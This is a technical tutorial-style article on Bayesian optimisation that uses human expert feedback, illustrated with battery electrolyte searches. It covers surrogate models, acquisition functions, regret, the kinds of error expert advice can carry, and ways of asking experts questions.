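# Black-box optimisation with biased or noisy expert feedback

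## How the search works and where the expert comes in

Black-box optimisation is the search for the input that gives a function its best value when the searcher can only try inputs and record the results. Engineers, chemists and machine-learning researchers face this problem when a design has several settings and they have to build and test a combination to find out how good it is. When each test is slow or expensive, a common method is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next test. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces the method to work by Harold Kushner and Jonas Močkus in the 1960s and 1970s.

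The basic method does not use expert advice. Laboratories employ people with views about which designs will work, and a search that used those views well might need fewer tests. However, some of the views are wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

### One test a week

In a lithium-ion battery, the electrolyte is the liquid that carries ions between the electrodes. Its recipe specifies which salts, solvents and additives go in, and how much of each. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) notes that long cycling tests make it impractical to try every combination. *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the time to build and test one prototype cell at a week or more. Five ingredients at ten possible amounts each make 100,000 recipes, and testing one a week would take about 1,900 years.

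Let $x$ be a recipe and let the objective $f(x)$ be the life of the resulting cell, in hundreds of charging cycles. A test, or evaluation, returns $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. Frazier lists the conditions that suit Bayesian optimisation: typically no more than about twenty inputs, a budget of at most a few hundred evaluations, a continuous objective, and no derivatives or known shape to exploit. Electrolytes may not meet the continuity condition, because interactions among the components can make performance jump. A model that assumes smoothness will blur such a jump, but a chemist may well know where it is.

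The search is a loop. The laboratory tests a few starting recipes, picked at random or spread evenly over the possibilities. Software fits a surrogate, the probabilistic model of the objective, to the results. It then scores every candidate recipe with an acquisition function, which is computed from the surrogate. The laboratory tests the recipe with the highest score, the software refits the surrogate with the new result included, and the cycle repeats. When the budget runs out, the laboratory takes either the best recipe it has tested or the one with the highest predicted value. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, suggest that the predicted value can be the better guide when tests are noisy or sparse.

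### The surrogate

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of recipes are jointly normal. A mean function and a kernel define it. The mean function $m(x)$ is the predicted value at recipe $x$ before any test, and is often constant. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the covariance between the values at two recipes, and is large when the recipes are alike. A common kernel is $k(x,x') = s^2 \exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 / 2\ell^2)$, where $s^2$ is the variance before any test and the length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance.

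After $n$ tests, the surrogate's value at an untested recipe $x$ has a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + k_x^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1} k_x$$

Here $k_x$ lists the covariances between $x$ and the tested recipes, $K$ holds the covariances among the tested recipes, $\tau^2$ is the noise variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. The vectors $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{m}$ hold the test results and the prior guesses for them. The mean starts at the prior guess for $x$ and moves according to how far the test results differed from their prior guesses, with recipes similar to $x$ generally counting for more. The variance starts at its prior level and falls as more recipes near $x$ are tested.

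For example, suppose the prior mean is 3, the prior variance is 4, the noise variance is 1, and the first cell scores 6. A similar recipe, whose covariance with the tested one is 3.6, then has a mean of 3 + (3.6/5) × 3 = 5.16 and a variance of 4 − 3.6²/5 = 1.41. A recipe with zero covariance keeps its prior mean and variance.

Under the surrogate model, the band of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean contains the true value with 95 per cent probability. If the kernel is wrong, the band can be narrow and in the wrong place. This is a real concern at the start of a search. Xu and colleagues, for example, begin their experiments with three tested designs, which give very little information about a length-scale.

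### Choosing the next test, with and without an opinion

Two acquisition functions recur throughout the literature. The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

A larger $\beta$ steers the search towards recipes we know little about. In papers that minimise the objective, the equivalent rule is to pick the recipe with the smallest lower bound, $\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$.

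Expected improvement is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best value so far, $f^+$, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu(x) - f^+)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - f^+}{\sigma(x)}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal.

Suppose design A has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and design B has mean 4 and standard deviation 3. With $\beta = 2$, the upper confidence bound is 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 for A and 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 for B, so the laboratory tests B. It would test A only if $\beta$ were below 0.5. Expected improvement also favours B, with a score of 0.76 against 0.40 for A if the best value so far is 5.

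A battery chemist now looks at both recipes and says that A is better. This mostly doesn't contradict the search, because the surrogate already puts the chance that A beats B at 62 per cent if the two estimates are independent. The search ranked B higher because B might be very good, even though it probably isn't. The chemist's remark should therefore change the choice only if it makes a very good B unlikely enough, which depends on how reliable the chemist is.

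*Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) treats a comparison like this as noisy evidence about the objective. In the following application of its error model to A and B, the fallible chemist picks the better of two designs about three times in four when their true values differ by 3.

| Chemist's answer | A: mean, s.d. | A: score | B: mean, s.d. | B: score | Next test |
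|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0, 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.0, 3.0 | 10.0 | B |
| "A", from a fallible chemist | 5.1, 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.8, 2.7 | 8.2 | B |
| "A", from a chemist who never errs | 5.2, 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.3, 2.1 | 6.5 | A |

Nearly all the change is in B's score, where the surrogate had the least data. The fallible chemist's answer lowers that score by almost two points, but B still ranks first. The calculation also assumes that the chemist's mistakes are random. If the chemist marks down everything that resembles B because of one bad batch years ago, the table is wrong, and asking the chemist again won't correct it.

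Yu and colleagues describe a much simpler way to involve the chemist in the loop. The software lists its top few candidates, and the chemist picks one or rejects them all and proposes another. This takes a few lines of code, but it makes the chemist's choice final at that step, however accurate or inaccurate their past choices have been.

### Why ask at all

The main argument for asking experts is that they have knowledge the surrogate lacks. In *Looping in the Human*, Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023) point out that the search usually runs on a few numerical features because chemical data are scarce, while a chemist can judge a material on much more. But chemists struggle to express their judgement in numbers, which is why so much of the research is about how to ask them.

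The evidence on whether experts help is mixed. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites an experiment by Kanarik and colleagues in which expert knowledge sped up the early part of a search, but the algorithm alone was more efficient later. Searches without an expert have done well on electrolytes. The robotic search in *Autonomous discovery of battery electrolytes with robotic experimentation and machine-learning* (2020) found a sodium electrolyte that, in its authors' view, a human-guided process may have missed. A later robotic search, described in *Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning* (2021), found an unreported conductivity optimum in a well-studied family of recipes, at an estimated three times the speed of a manual search. Neither result shows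 whether a robot and a chemist working together would have done better.

Xu and colleagues address that question more directly. They worked with four battery specialists on four electrolyte problems. On one of the two familiar problems, the specialists' own choices beat plain Bayesian optimisation, which is the same search without an expert. On the two problems with new classes of material, their choices did worse than random sampling. The specialists had post-doctoral knowledge of the field, so credentials alone don't show how far to trust someone on a particular problem.

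### Regret

Comparing searches requires a measure of how well each one went. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible value, $f(x^*)$. Simple regret uses only the best design found so far:

$$S_T = f(x^*) - \max_{t \le T} f(x_t)$$

Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall of every evaluation:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[f(x^*) - f(x_t)\right]$$

Let the best possible recipe have a value of 10, and let four tested recipes have true values 4, 7, 6 and 9.

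| Evaluation | True value | Shortfall | Simple regret | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 14 |

If the third cell had failed completely, with a value of 0, simple regret would still end at 1, but cumulative regret would end at 20. A laboratory that throws its failed cells away should care mainly about simple regret. Cumulative regret matters more when each trial has its own consequences, such as when a factory sells what it makes during the search.

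Much of the theory concerns cumulative regret, $R_T$. Yu and colleagues restate a theorem by Srinivas and colleagues for the upper confidence bound. If the multiplier follows a suitable schedule, then with high probability $R_T$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\beta_T^2\gamma_T}$, where $\beta_T$ is the multiplier at step $T$ and $\gamma_T$ measures how much $T$ tests can reveal about the objective. For common kernels this grows more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall per test shrinks towards zero. Simple regret cannot exceed that average (in the table, simple regret is 1 and the average is 14/4 = 3.5), so it shrinks too. The theorem describes the long run, though, and thirty weeks of laboratory testing may be too short to reach it.

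Nobody can compute regret during a real search, because that requires knowing the best possible value. Researchers report it on artificial functions whose optimum they know. For their battery problems, Xu and colleagues plot the best observed value instead.

### Advice and measurement

The chemist in the electrolyte search gives advice. The cell's lifetime doesn't depend on the chemist's opinion, and a week on the test bench will measure it, with some noise. In other searches, a person's judgement is itself the measurement. When engineers tune an exoskeleton or a haptic display to suit its wearer, they have to ask the wearer. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) describes burdensome user evaluations as the only way to measure the objective in such problems.

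The two cases are easy to confuse because both can involve asking the expert which of two options is better. Haltia and colleagues distinguish them by what the answer is evidence about. In their method, the answer is evidence about an objective that the laboratory can also observe directly. In preferential Bayesian optimisation, the branch of the field that uses only comparisons, the hidden preference is itself the objective to maximise.

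When the expert advises, test results can expose a systematic error in the advice. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) builds its method on this. The expert's reliability is unknown at the start, and the optimiser infers it by comparing the feedback with the outcomes as they come in. When the expert's judgement is the only measurement, asking again averages out inconsistency but not bias, and there is no independent result to reveal the bias. That may not matter for comfort, since a wearer's settled opinion is arguably what the designer wants, but it matters a great deal when the judgement stands in for something else, such as how a product will last over ten years.

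Xu and colleagues report that their specialists took between a few seconds and several minutes to label a design, and they treat that time as negligible compared with a week of testing. This is fair for the specialists' time, but a bad answer can also waste the week by leading the laboratory to test the wrong recipe.

### The decisions, in order

Someone about to run a search with an expert has five things to settle, and each narrows the choices that follow.

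1. Which errors to expect. A chemist who gives different answers on different days needs a noise term or repeated questions. A chemist with a fixed prejudice needs checking against test results.
2. What to ask. Xu and colleagues ask for a yes or no on a proposed design, and Adachi and colleagues ask for a choice between two. Other methods ask for a number, or for a map of where the best design probably lies.
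3. How the answers enter the loop. They can supply the starting designs, inform the surrogate, alter the acquisition function, or decide between finished candidates. The same sentence from the same chemist can have very different effects at each of these points.
4. How to set trust, meaning how strongly the answers may change the next test. The person running the search can fix it in advance, let it fade on a schedule, or let the results move it.
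5. How to check the result. The natural comparison is plain Bayesian optimisation on the same budget, but a laboratory with one test a week will rarely be able to run its search twice. It can at least write down what the expert predicted before each result comes in, and it has to start doing so with the first cell.

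## The ways expert feedback goes wrong

Suppose the battery chemist writes down a predicted lifetime for every recipe before the laboratory tests any of them. The prediction for recipe $x$ has three parts:

$$u(x) = g(x) + b(x) + \eta(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the objective as the expert sees it, $b(x)$ is a systematic error that stays the same each time the expert answers, and $\eta(x)$ is noise that varies between answers and averages zero. An expert who saw the whole problem would have $g = f$, but most see only part of it, so $g$ differs from $f$ even without any error of judgement. It is hard to separate $g$ from $b$ using the expert's answers, since neither changes when the question is repeated. The distinction matters because a partial view may contain information that the surrogate lacks, while $b$ is only error.

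### Errors of judgement

Blumer and colleagues needed a supply of flawed feedback to train their optimiser on, and they defined six distortions for the purpose.

| Error | Effect on the feedback | Size in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | $\eta(x) \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$ | $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.2 |
| Noise that grows away from familiar ground | $\eta(x) \sim N(0, (\sigma_{\max} r(x))^2)$, where $r(x)$ is the distance from a "knowledge centre", scaled to at most 1 | $\sigma_{\max}$ from 0 to 1 |
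| Constant shift | $b(x) = \delta$ | $\delta$ from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Smooth bias | $b(x) = h(x)$, a random draw from a Gaussian process | cap on the standard deviation from 0.2 to 1 |
| Local over- or underestimation | $b(x) = \pm m\,d(\lVert x - c\rVert)$, where $d$ falls with distance from a centre $c$ | $m$ from 0.2 to 1, one or two centres |
| Complete failure | $u(x) = h(x)$, a random function unrelated to the objective | same spread as the signal it replaces |

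They set these ranges arbitrarily, so the last column is no guide to how large human errors are.

A chemist who predicts 800 cycles for a recipe on Monday and 900 on Thursday is noisy, and the noise is constant if the predictions vary this much for every recipe. The noise can also depend on the recipe. A chemist who has spent a career on carbonate solvents may give consistent predictions for those and erratic ones for ionic liquids. An optimist who adds a hundred cycles to every prediction has a constant bias. A chemist who believes that more additive always helps a little has a smooth bias, because the predictions drift gradually from the truth as the amount of additive changes. One who marks down recipes that resemble a single bad batch underestimates locally.

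Feedback might fail completely if a chemist misunderstood the question and scored the recipes on cost. The simulated version is a smooth function with a normal-looking spread, and the feedback alone does not reveal the failure.

Deliberate misdirection needs a different formula. For their simulated expert, who accepts or rejects each proposed design, Xu and colleagues use a rule that, for an objective to be maximised, reads

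$$P(\text{accept } x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a\,q(x)}}$$

where $q(x)$ rescales the objective to run from −3 at the worst design to 3 at the best. With $a = 1$ the expert accepts the best design 95 per cent of the time and the worst 5 per cent. With $a = 0$ the answers are coin tosses, and with $a = -1$ the two percentages swap. Few chemists sabotage their own laboratory, but an honest chemist with a theory that is exactly backwards gives the same answers.

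Claims that a method works despite "adversarial" advice are hard to compare because papers build the adversary differently. *HapBO* (2026) and *DisCoMBO* (2026) centre the misleading belief on the worst known design. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) divides the design space into slices and has the adversary recommend the slice with the lowest total value, which may not contain the worst design.

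An expert who reliably reverses the ranking is still informative, because an optimiser that considers this possibility can reverse it back. Errors that consistently point to a different world can do more damage. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) compares two experts in a related problem, where a learner chooses repeatedly among actions and also sees data from an expert. Both experts are right with probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise, the "mistaken" expert picks at random among the wrong actions, while the "adversarial" expert picks the action that would be best in a different world. At worst, the mistaken expert's data didn't help the learner. When $\epsilon$ was low, the adversarial expert's data fitted the wrong world so well that the learner had higher regret than it would have had with no expert data.

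All of these errors can also change during the search, in which case $g$, $b$ and $\eta$ need a time index. *BO-Muse* (2023) assumes that experts learn from the test results and that the gap between their mental model and the objective closes. Xu and colleagues suggest writing the change as $g_{t+1} = F(g_t, x_t, y_t)$, so that each new result updates the expert's belief, but they leave the choice of $F$ to future work. They also simulated an expert who starts at random and becomes informative. Keeping only the five most recent labels improved simple regret slightly at first, by an amount that depended on how fast the expert learned, but considerably increased the number of questions. Advice may not improve over time, and *DisCoMBO* includes a test in which it alternates between good and misleading. Blumer and colleagues hold the feedback fixed for the whole run and list this as a limitation.

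Experts are also harder to evaluate when they learn from the results. A chemist who has seen the results for some recipes will tend to agree with them, so the chemist's later predictions for those recipes are a poor guide to how accurately they will predict the next one.

### Partial knowledge

An expert can make no error of judgement at all and still give bad advice. Blumer and colleagues construct this case by dividing the inputs into those that only the optimiser sees, those that only the expert sees, and those they share. The objective is then

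$$f = \frac{(1-w)\,f_{\text{opt}} + w\,f_{\text{exp}}}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2 + w^2}}$$

where $f_{\text{opt}}$ depends on the optimiser's private inputs, $f_{\text{exp}}$ depends on everything the expert sees, and $w$ is the weight of the expert's part. The undistorted feedback is $g = f_{\text{exp}}$. If the two parts are independent and vary equally, the correlation between $g$ and $f$ is $w/\sqrt{(1-w)^2+w^2}$. That is 0.95 for $w = 0.75$, 0.71 for $w = 0.5$ and 0.32 for $w = 0.25$. In the last case the expert is exactly right about something that matters little.

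Expert feedback can help even when it correlates only weakly with the objective. *HapBO* set the correlation between the expert's belief and the objective to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At every level, nearly all the methods that used the belief did better than those that didn't, though the advantage shrank as the correlation fell. Feedback does harm when the part of the problem missing from the expert's belief determines where the optimum is.

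Exact feedback about the wrong quantity can harm a search more than rough feedback about the right one, as one of Blumer and colleagues' engineering examples shows. The task is to find the wing section with the highest ratio of lift to drag, but the feedback is the lift alone, calculated without error. Lift rises with the wing's angle to the air until the wing stalls, while the ratio peaks at a much smaller angle, about 5 to 7 degrees, because drag also grows. To score each search, they measured the remaining gap to the best available design as a share of the starting gap and added this up over 30 tests, so lower is better. Testing designs in order of their lift scored 24.2, about twice the 12.7 for picking at random. The same rule scored 0.02 when the feedback was a rougher estimate of the correct ratio.

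The feedback in their chemical reactor example can be similarly misleading. A turns into the desired product B, which then turns into a by-product C, and the feedback is the share of A that has reacted. With their rate constants and a temperature of 350 kelvin, 63 per cent of A reacts at a residence time of 0.09, and the yield of B is 36 per cent. At a residence time of 0.5, 99.6 per cent of A reacts, but the yield of B falls to 2 per cent.

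Some experts see every input but weigh the inputs wrongly. Blumer and colleagues model this with an objective that is the scaled sum of three hidden factors, $f = (z_1 + z_2 + z_3)/\sqrt{3}$. The expert reports $g = \sum_k a_k z_k$, where the squared weights add up to one and some of the factors are decoys with no effect on the objective. If all factors are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between $g$ and $f$ is the total weight on the real factors divided by $\sqrt{3}$. For example, if a chemist puts a weight of 0.6 on one real factor and 0.8 on the mixture's irrelevant colour, the correlation is 0.35.

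Real experts make mistakes of this sort. Xu and colleagues asked their battery specialists to explain their reasoning about a solid electrolyte made of a polymer and ceramic particles. The specialists knew that particles can clump together and that clumping lowers conductivity. Most of them therefore expected an intermediate particle size to be best, and expected conductivity to keep rising with the ceramic content. They had the right mechanism but applied it to the wrong input. In the data, smaller particles were always better, because thorough mixing had prevented them from clumping, while the ceramic content had an intermediate optimum, because adding too much did cause clumping.

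The same specialists knew part of the answer for the more familiar liquid electrolytes. For the standard recipe, they generally agreed on about 30 per cent ethylene carbonate and a salt concentration of 1 mole per litre, but had no firm view on the ratio of the other two solvents. For a variant that replaced one solvent with another none of them knew, they put the best salt concentration at about 1.5, and the true value was 1.35. An optimiser could use an expert's knowledge of one input and ignore the expert on another, if the question let the expert say which inputs they knew about.

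### Holding information and still misleading

An expert who predicts badly can still offer useful information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. The outcome is $Y = X + U$ plus noise. An algorithm is given only $X$. The expert sees both $X$ and $U$ but registers only whether each is above or below average, and so predicts $\hat{Y} = \text{sign}(X) + \text{sign}(U)$ plus noise.

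For example, let $X$ and $U$ be independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviations of 3 and 1, and leave out the noise. The algorithm predicts $X$ and has a root mean square error of 1.0. The expert's error is much larger, at 2.37, but the expert's answer can still improve the algorithm's prediction. Anyone who knows $X$ can subtract its sign from the expert's answer to get the sign of $U$, which is not available to the algorithm. Adding the sign of $U$ to the algorithm's prediction, with the best weight, reduces the error to 0.60.

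Alur and colleagues found the same pattern in emergency physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but there was strong evidence that their decisions reflected information missing from the score. A battery laboratory with ten tested cells would struggle to detect such a contribution, because it has far less data than a hospital.

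The expert is therefore useful to the optimiser if their answers improve on what the surrogate already predicts, and if the method can extract that improvement without also importing the expert's errors. Raw accuracy does not measure either of these. A laboratory that took the figure of 2.37 at face value would dismiss a useful expert, though it would be a worse mistake to accept the expert's predictions uncorrected.

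### Why repeating the question doesn't remove bias

If a chemist answers the same question $n$ times, the average of the answers has a noise variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The bias $b$ is in every answer, so it is also in the average. The root mean square error is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

With $b = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the error is 2.24 for one answer, 1.41 for four and 1.02 for a hundred. The first three repeats reduce it by 0.82 and the next 96 by only 0.39, and no number of repeats brings it below 1. The formula also holds only if the answers are independent. A chemist who remembers Monday's answer will probably repeat it on Thursday, so the two answers will agree but still contain the same noise.

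Asking several chemists helps more when their biases differ. Xu and colleagues' specialists mostly shared the same wrong expectation about particle size, so a majority vote would have given the same wrong answer. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) considers doctors who have private information about their patients but process it with an incorrect model. In one such scenario, combining the doctors' judgements gave only limited improvement.

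Many optimisers have no term for bias. *Multi-Information Source Optimization* (2016) notes that earlier methods for combining several sources often assumed that each was unbiased, with noise independent of the others. The method of Haltia and colleagues treats any gap between the expert's mental model and the objective as noise, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Ignoring bias can make an optimiser overconfident. In the example above, a model with only a noise term would give the average of a hundred answers a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2, but the average is off by 1.

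Adachi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their theory. With a good user belief, the objective stays within the uncertainty band of the model that combines the belief with the test data, whereas a bad belief adds an error in the mean that the band doesn't cover. Such errors can leave a laboratory worse off than if it had never consulted the expert. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, note that searches using cheap approximations can cost more than plain Bayesian optimisation when the approximations are poor.

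### Ranking errors

A laboratory looking for the best recipe mostly needs the expert to rank recipes correctly. Suppose two experts score recipes P, Q and R without noise. The first scores every recipe 3 points too high, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The second scores P and R exactly but Q 2 points too high, which can move Q above a better recipe.

| Design | True value | First expert | Second expert |
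|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Q | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| R | 7 | 10 | 7 |

The first expert ranks the designs perfectly despite a root mean square error of 3, while the second has an error of only 1.15 but would lead the laboratory to the wrong design.

A constant shift is harmless only when the optimiser compares the expert's scores with each other. Suppose the laboratory has tested P and found its value to be 10. If it compares the first expert's score for Q with that result, Q looks better by 2. A shift also affects yes-or-no answers. In Xu and colleagues' formula with $a = 1$, an expert who is harsher by 3 units on the rescaled objective accepts the best design half the time instead of 95 per cent.

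Comparisons avoid the problem of shifts. In *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022) describe the expert's belief as a biased version of the objective, and note that comparisons reveal this belief only up to a monotonic transformation. Comparisons therefore show how the expert ranks the designs, but not the size of the differences between them.

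Noise causes ranking errors too. Suppose two designs differ by 1 and the expert scores each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the probability of putting the worse design first is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.24$$

Haltia and colleagues use this comparison model. The probability of ranking the worse design higher rises to 36 per cent for designs that differ by 0.5 and drops to 2 per cent for designs that differ by 3. Random ranking errors therefore occur mostly between designs of similar quality, where choosing the worse one makes little difference. Averaging four scores for each design reduces the 24 per cent probability to 8 per cent. Errors from bias don't follow this pattern. If an expert overestimates a single design by 2, it ranks above every design that is better by less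 than 2, every time.

Experts with the same accuracy can speed up optimisation by very different amounts, which is one reason to be careful with statements such as "the expert is right 80 per cent of the time". Huang and colleagues simulated experts with 80 per cent accuracy on a range of test functions, and the speed-up over plain Bayesian optimisation ranged from none to a factor of 25.

How accurate the expert has to be also depends on how noisy the measurements are. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) simulated experts choosing among four alternatives. On two-dimensional functions measured without noise, the search beat plain Bayesian optimisation only if the expert chose the best alternative 75 per cent of the time. With 5 per cent measurement noise, 25 per cent was enough to match it, the rate expected from random choice. An inaccurate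 expert may therefore hinder the search only when measurements are precise.

### What the tests can reveal

The laboratory can check the expert only at designs it has tested, using the difference $u(x) - y(x)$ between the prediction and the result. A constant shift is the easiest error to find because it appears in every difference. If the expert's noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the test's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference over four cells estimates the shift with a standard error of 0.56, so a shift of 3 would be obvious but a shift of 0.5 would not.

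Noise and smooth bias are hard to tell apart in a handful of tests, since both produce differences of varying size and sign between the chemist's answers and the results. Asking the chemist about the same recipe several times takes a few minutes, and the spread of the answers gives an estimate of $\sigma$. Differences much larger than $\sigma$ and the test noise can explain must come from bias or a partial view. To recognise the bias as smooth, the laboratory also needs to test neighbouring recipes and check whether they share the same error.

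Reversed advice and complete failure affect the whole ranking, so they show up fairly soon, but three designs are too few to tell one from the other. An expert whose ranking is unrelated to the results will put three designs in exactly the reverse order one time in six. With five designs, the chance is one in 120.

Local errors are much harder to find. Suppose the expert is wrong in a region that covers 5 per cent of the search space. If the laboratory tests recipes at random, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten tests all miss the region, and a 21 per cent chance that thirty do.

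When a search follows an expert's advice, overestimates are easier to discover than underestimates. If the chemist overrates a region, the laboratory tests cells there, they fail, and it loses a few weeks. But the laboratory doesn't test a region the chemist underrates, so no result reveals the mistake. The chemist's predictions for the tested cells may all be accurate while the best recipe is in the region the chemist ruled out. The laboratory will find that error only by testing something the chemist advised against.

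## Choosing what to ask the expert

A battery chemist may know which of two recipes will last longer without being able to say how many cycles either will last. The form of the question affects which errors reach the optimiser and how long each answer takes. Time matters because, as Huang and colleagues point out, people can answer only a limited number of questions before they get tired or impatient.

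### Six forms of question

| Question | What the expert must know | Cost | Errors it avoids | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What will this recipe score?" | The objective's scale | Short, but hard to do well | Shows the size of a difference as well as its direction | Constant shifts, a scale that drifts, anchoring |
| "How likely is each recipe to be the best?" | The whole space, including how inputs interact | One long session | Shows where the expert is unsure | Overconfidence, which then affects every later test |
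| "Which ranges look promising?" | A lower and upper limit for each input | A few minutes | Saves questions about hopeless recipes | Leaving out the best recipe |
| "Which of these two is better?" | The order of two recipes | About half a minute | Constant shifts and differences of scale | Near-random answers on close pairs, circular answers |
| "Is this recipe worth testing?" | A threshold | Seconds to minutes | No numbers to calibrate | A threshold that moves or is too strict |
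| "Which of these few is best?" | The best of the list | More per round than a pair | Constant shifts | Overlooked options, a winner from a poor list |

Most researchers prefer comparisons to scores, although scores can carry more information. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) points out that a score out of 100 can take a hundred values while a comparison gives a single bit, and that scores also determine the ranking. But in its experiments across various tasks, scores were often much noisier than comparisons, and comparisons gave better estimates when their noise was low enough. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) derives a condition for this which, with enough answers, depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the true values, not on the number of items or questions. A laboratory can roughly estimate both noise levels by repeating a few questions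 of each kind.

A ranking worked out from an expert's scores can also differ from one the expert gives directly. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) compared the two using answers from online crowd workers and found stronger evidence of a difference in more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines. One possible reason is anchoring, where people's scores are pulled towards a reference value they have in mind. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, suspect that anchoring affected earlier studies that asked chemists to rate molecules on a scale, and they used comparisons to avoid it.

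An expert's belief about where the optimum lies can contain far more information than any single answer, but few chemists can say how likely each combination of five ingredients is to be the best. Haltia and colleagues object that much expertise is tacit, so a method that requires a probability distribution will miss a lot of it. A chemist may only be able to give a range for each ingredient, which defines a region of the search space.

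Xu and colleagues' algorithm COBOL uses accept or reject labels, which depend on a threshold that only the chemist knows. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, chemists selected or rejected compounds in batches. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical selections, a chemist's choices scored an average of 0.52 against their own choices when they saw the same compounds again, and only 0.28 against other chemists' choices.

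### What the optimiser assumes about an answer

To use an answer, the software needs an answer model, which gives the probability of each possible answer for any given values of the designs. The usual model for a score is Gaussian:

$$u(x) \sim N(g(x), \sigma^2)$$

As before, $g(x)$ is the expert's view of the objective $f$. If the software also assumes $g = f$, the surrogate treats the expert's score as a noisier test result. Suppose a recipe has a prior mean of 3 and a prior variance of 4. A score of 6 from a chemist with noise variance 4 moves the mean to 4.5, while a test result of 6 with noise variance 1 would move it to 5.4. The model assumes that the chemist uses the objective's scale, is equally noisy everywhere, and makes independent errors on different recipes. Smooth or local biases violate the last assumption.

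The standard model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each design a hidden score $r(x)$:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } x') = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(x'))}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them does not change the probabilities. A difference of 1.39 gives an 80 per cent chance that the expert prefers the higher-scoring design. The comparison model of Haltia and colleagues replaces the logistic curve with a normal distribution, which behaves similarly. When the expert chooses from a list, the denominator becomes the sum over all the options.

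The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single score for each option explains every answer, which a laboratory can test. If the chemist prefers P to Q with odds of 4 to 1, and Q to R with odds of 4 to 1, the model implies odds of 16 to 1 for P over R, a probability of about 94 per cent. Real preferences can be circular. A chemist might prefer P to Q for its conductivity, Q to R for its cost and R to P for its stability, and give the same three answers every time. The model fits these answers best with three equal scores, as it would for someone who answers at random.

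If the chemist is indifferent between two equally good recipes, picking one at random does little harm because the model already allows for random choices. A habit, such as always choosing the more familiar recipe, does harm because the model treats those choices as knowledge about which recipe is better. Choung and colleagues checked for one such habit, favouring one side of the screen, and didn't find it.

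Designs that the chemist cannot compare are a bigger problem. Someone who knows carbonate solvents well but has never worked with ionic liquids may have no basis for ranking one against the other. If the software forces an answer each time, the choices will be nearly random, which looks like evidence that the recipes are about equally good. The interface should therefore offer "about the same" and "I don't know" as separate answers, and the software should leave the "I don't know" answers out of the model.

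### How much one answer is worth

Suppose two recipes are equally likely to be the better one and the chemist picks correctly with probability $p$. The answer then carries this much information, in bits:

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Accuracy of one answer | Bits per answer | Majority of three correct | Majority of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 0.12 | 78.4% | 83.7% |
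| 80% | 0.28 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 97.2% | 99.1% |

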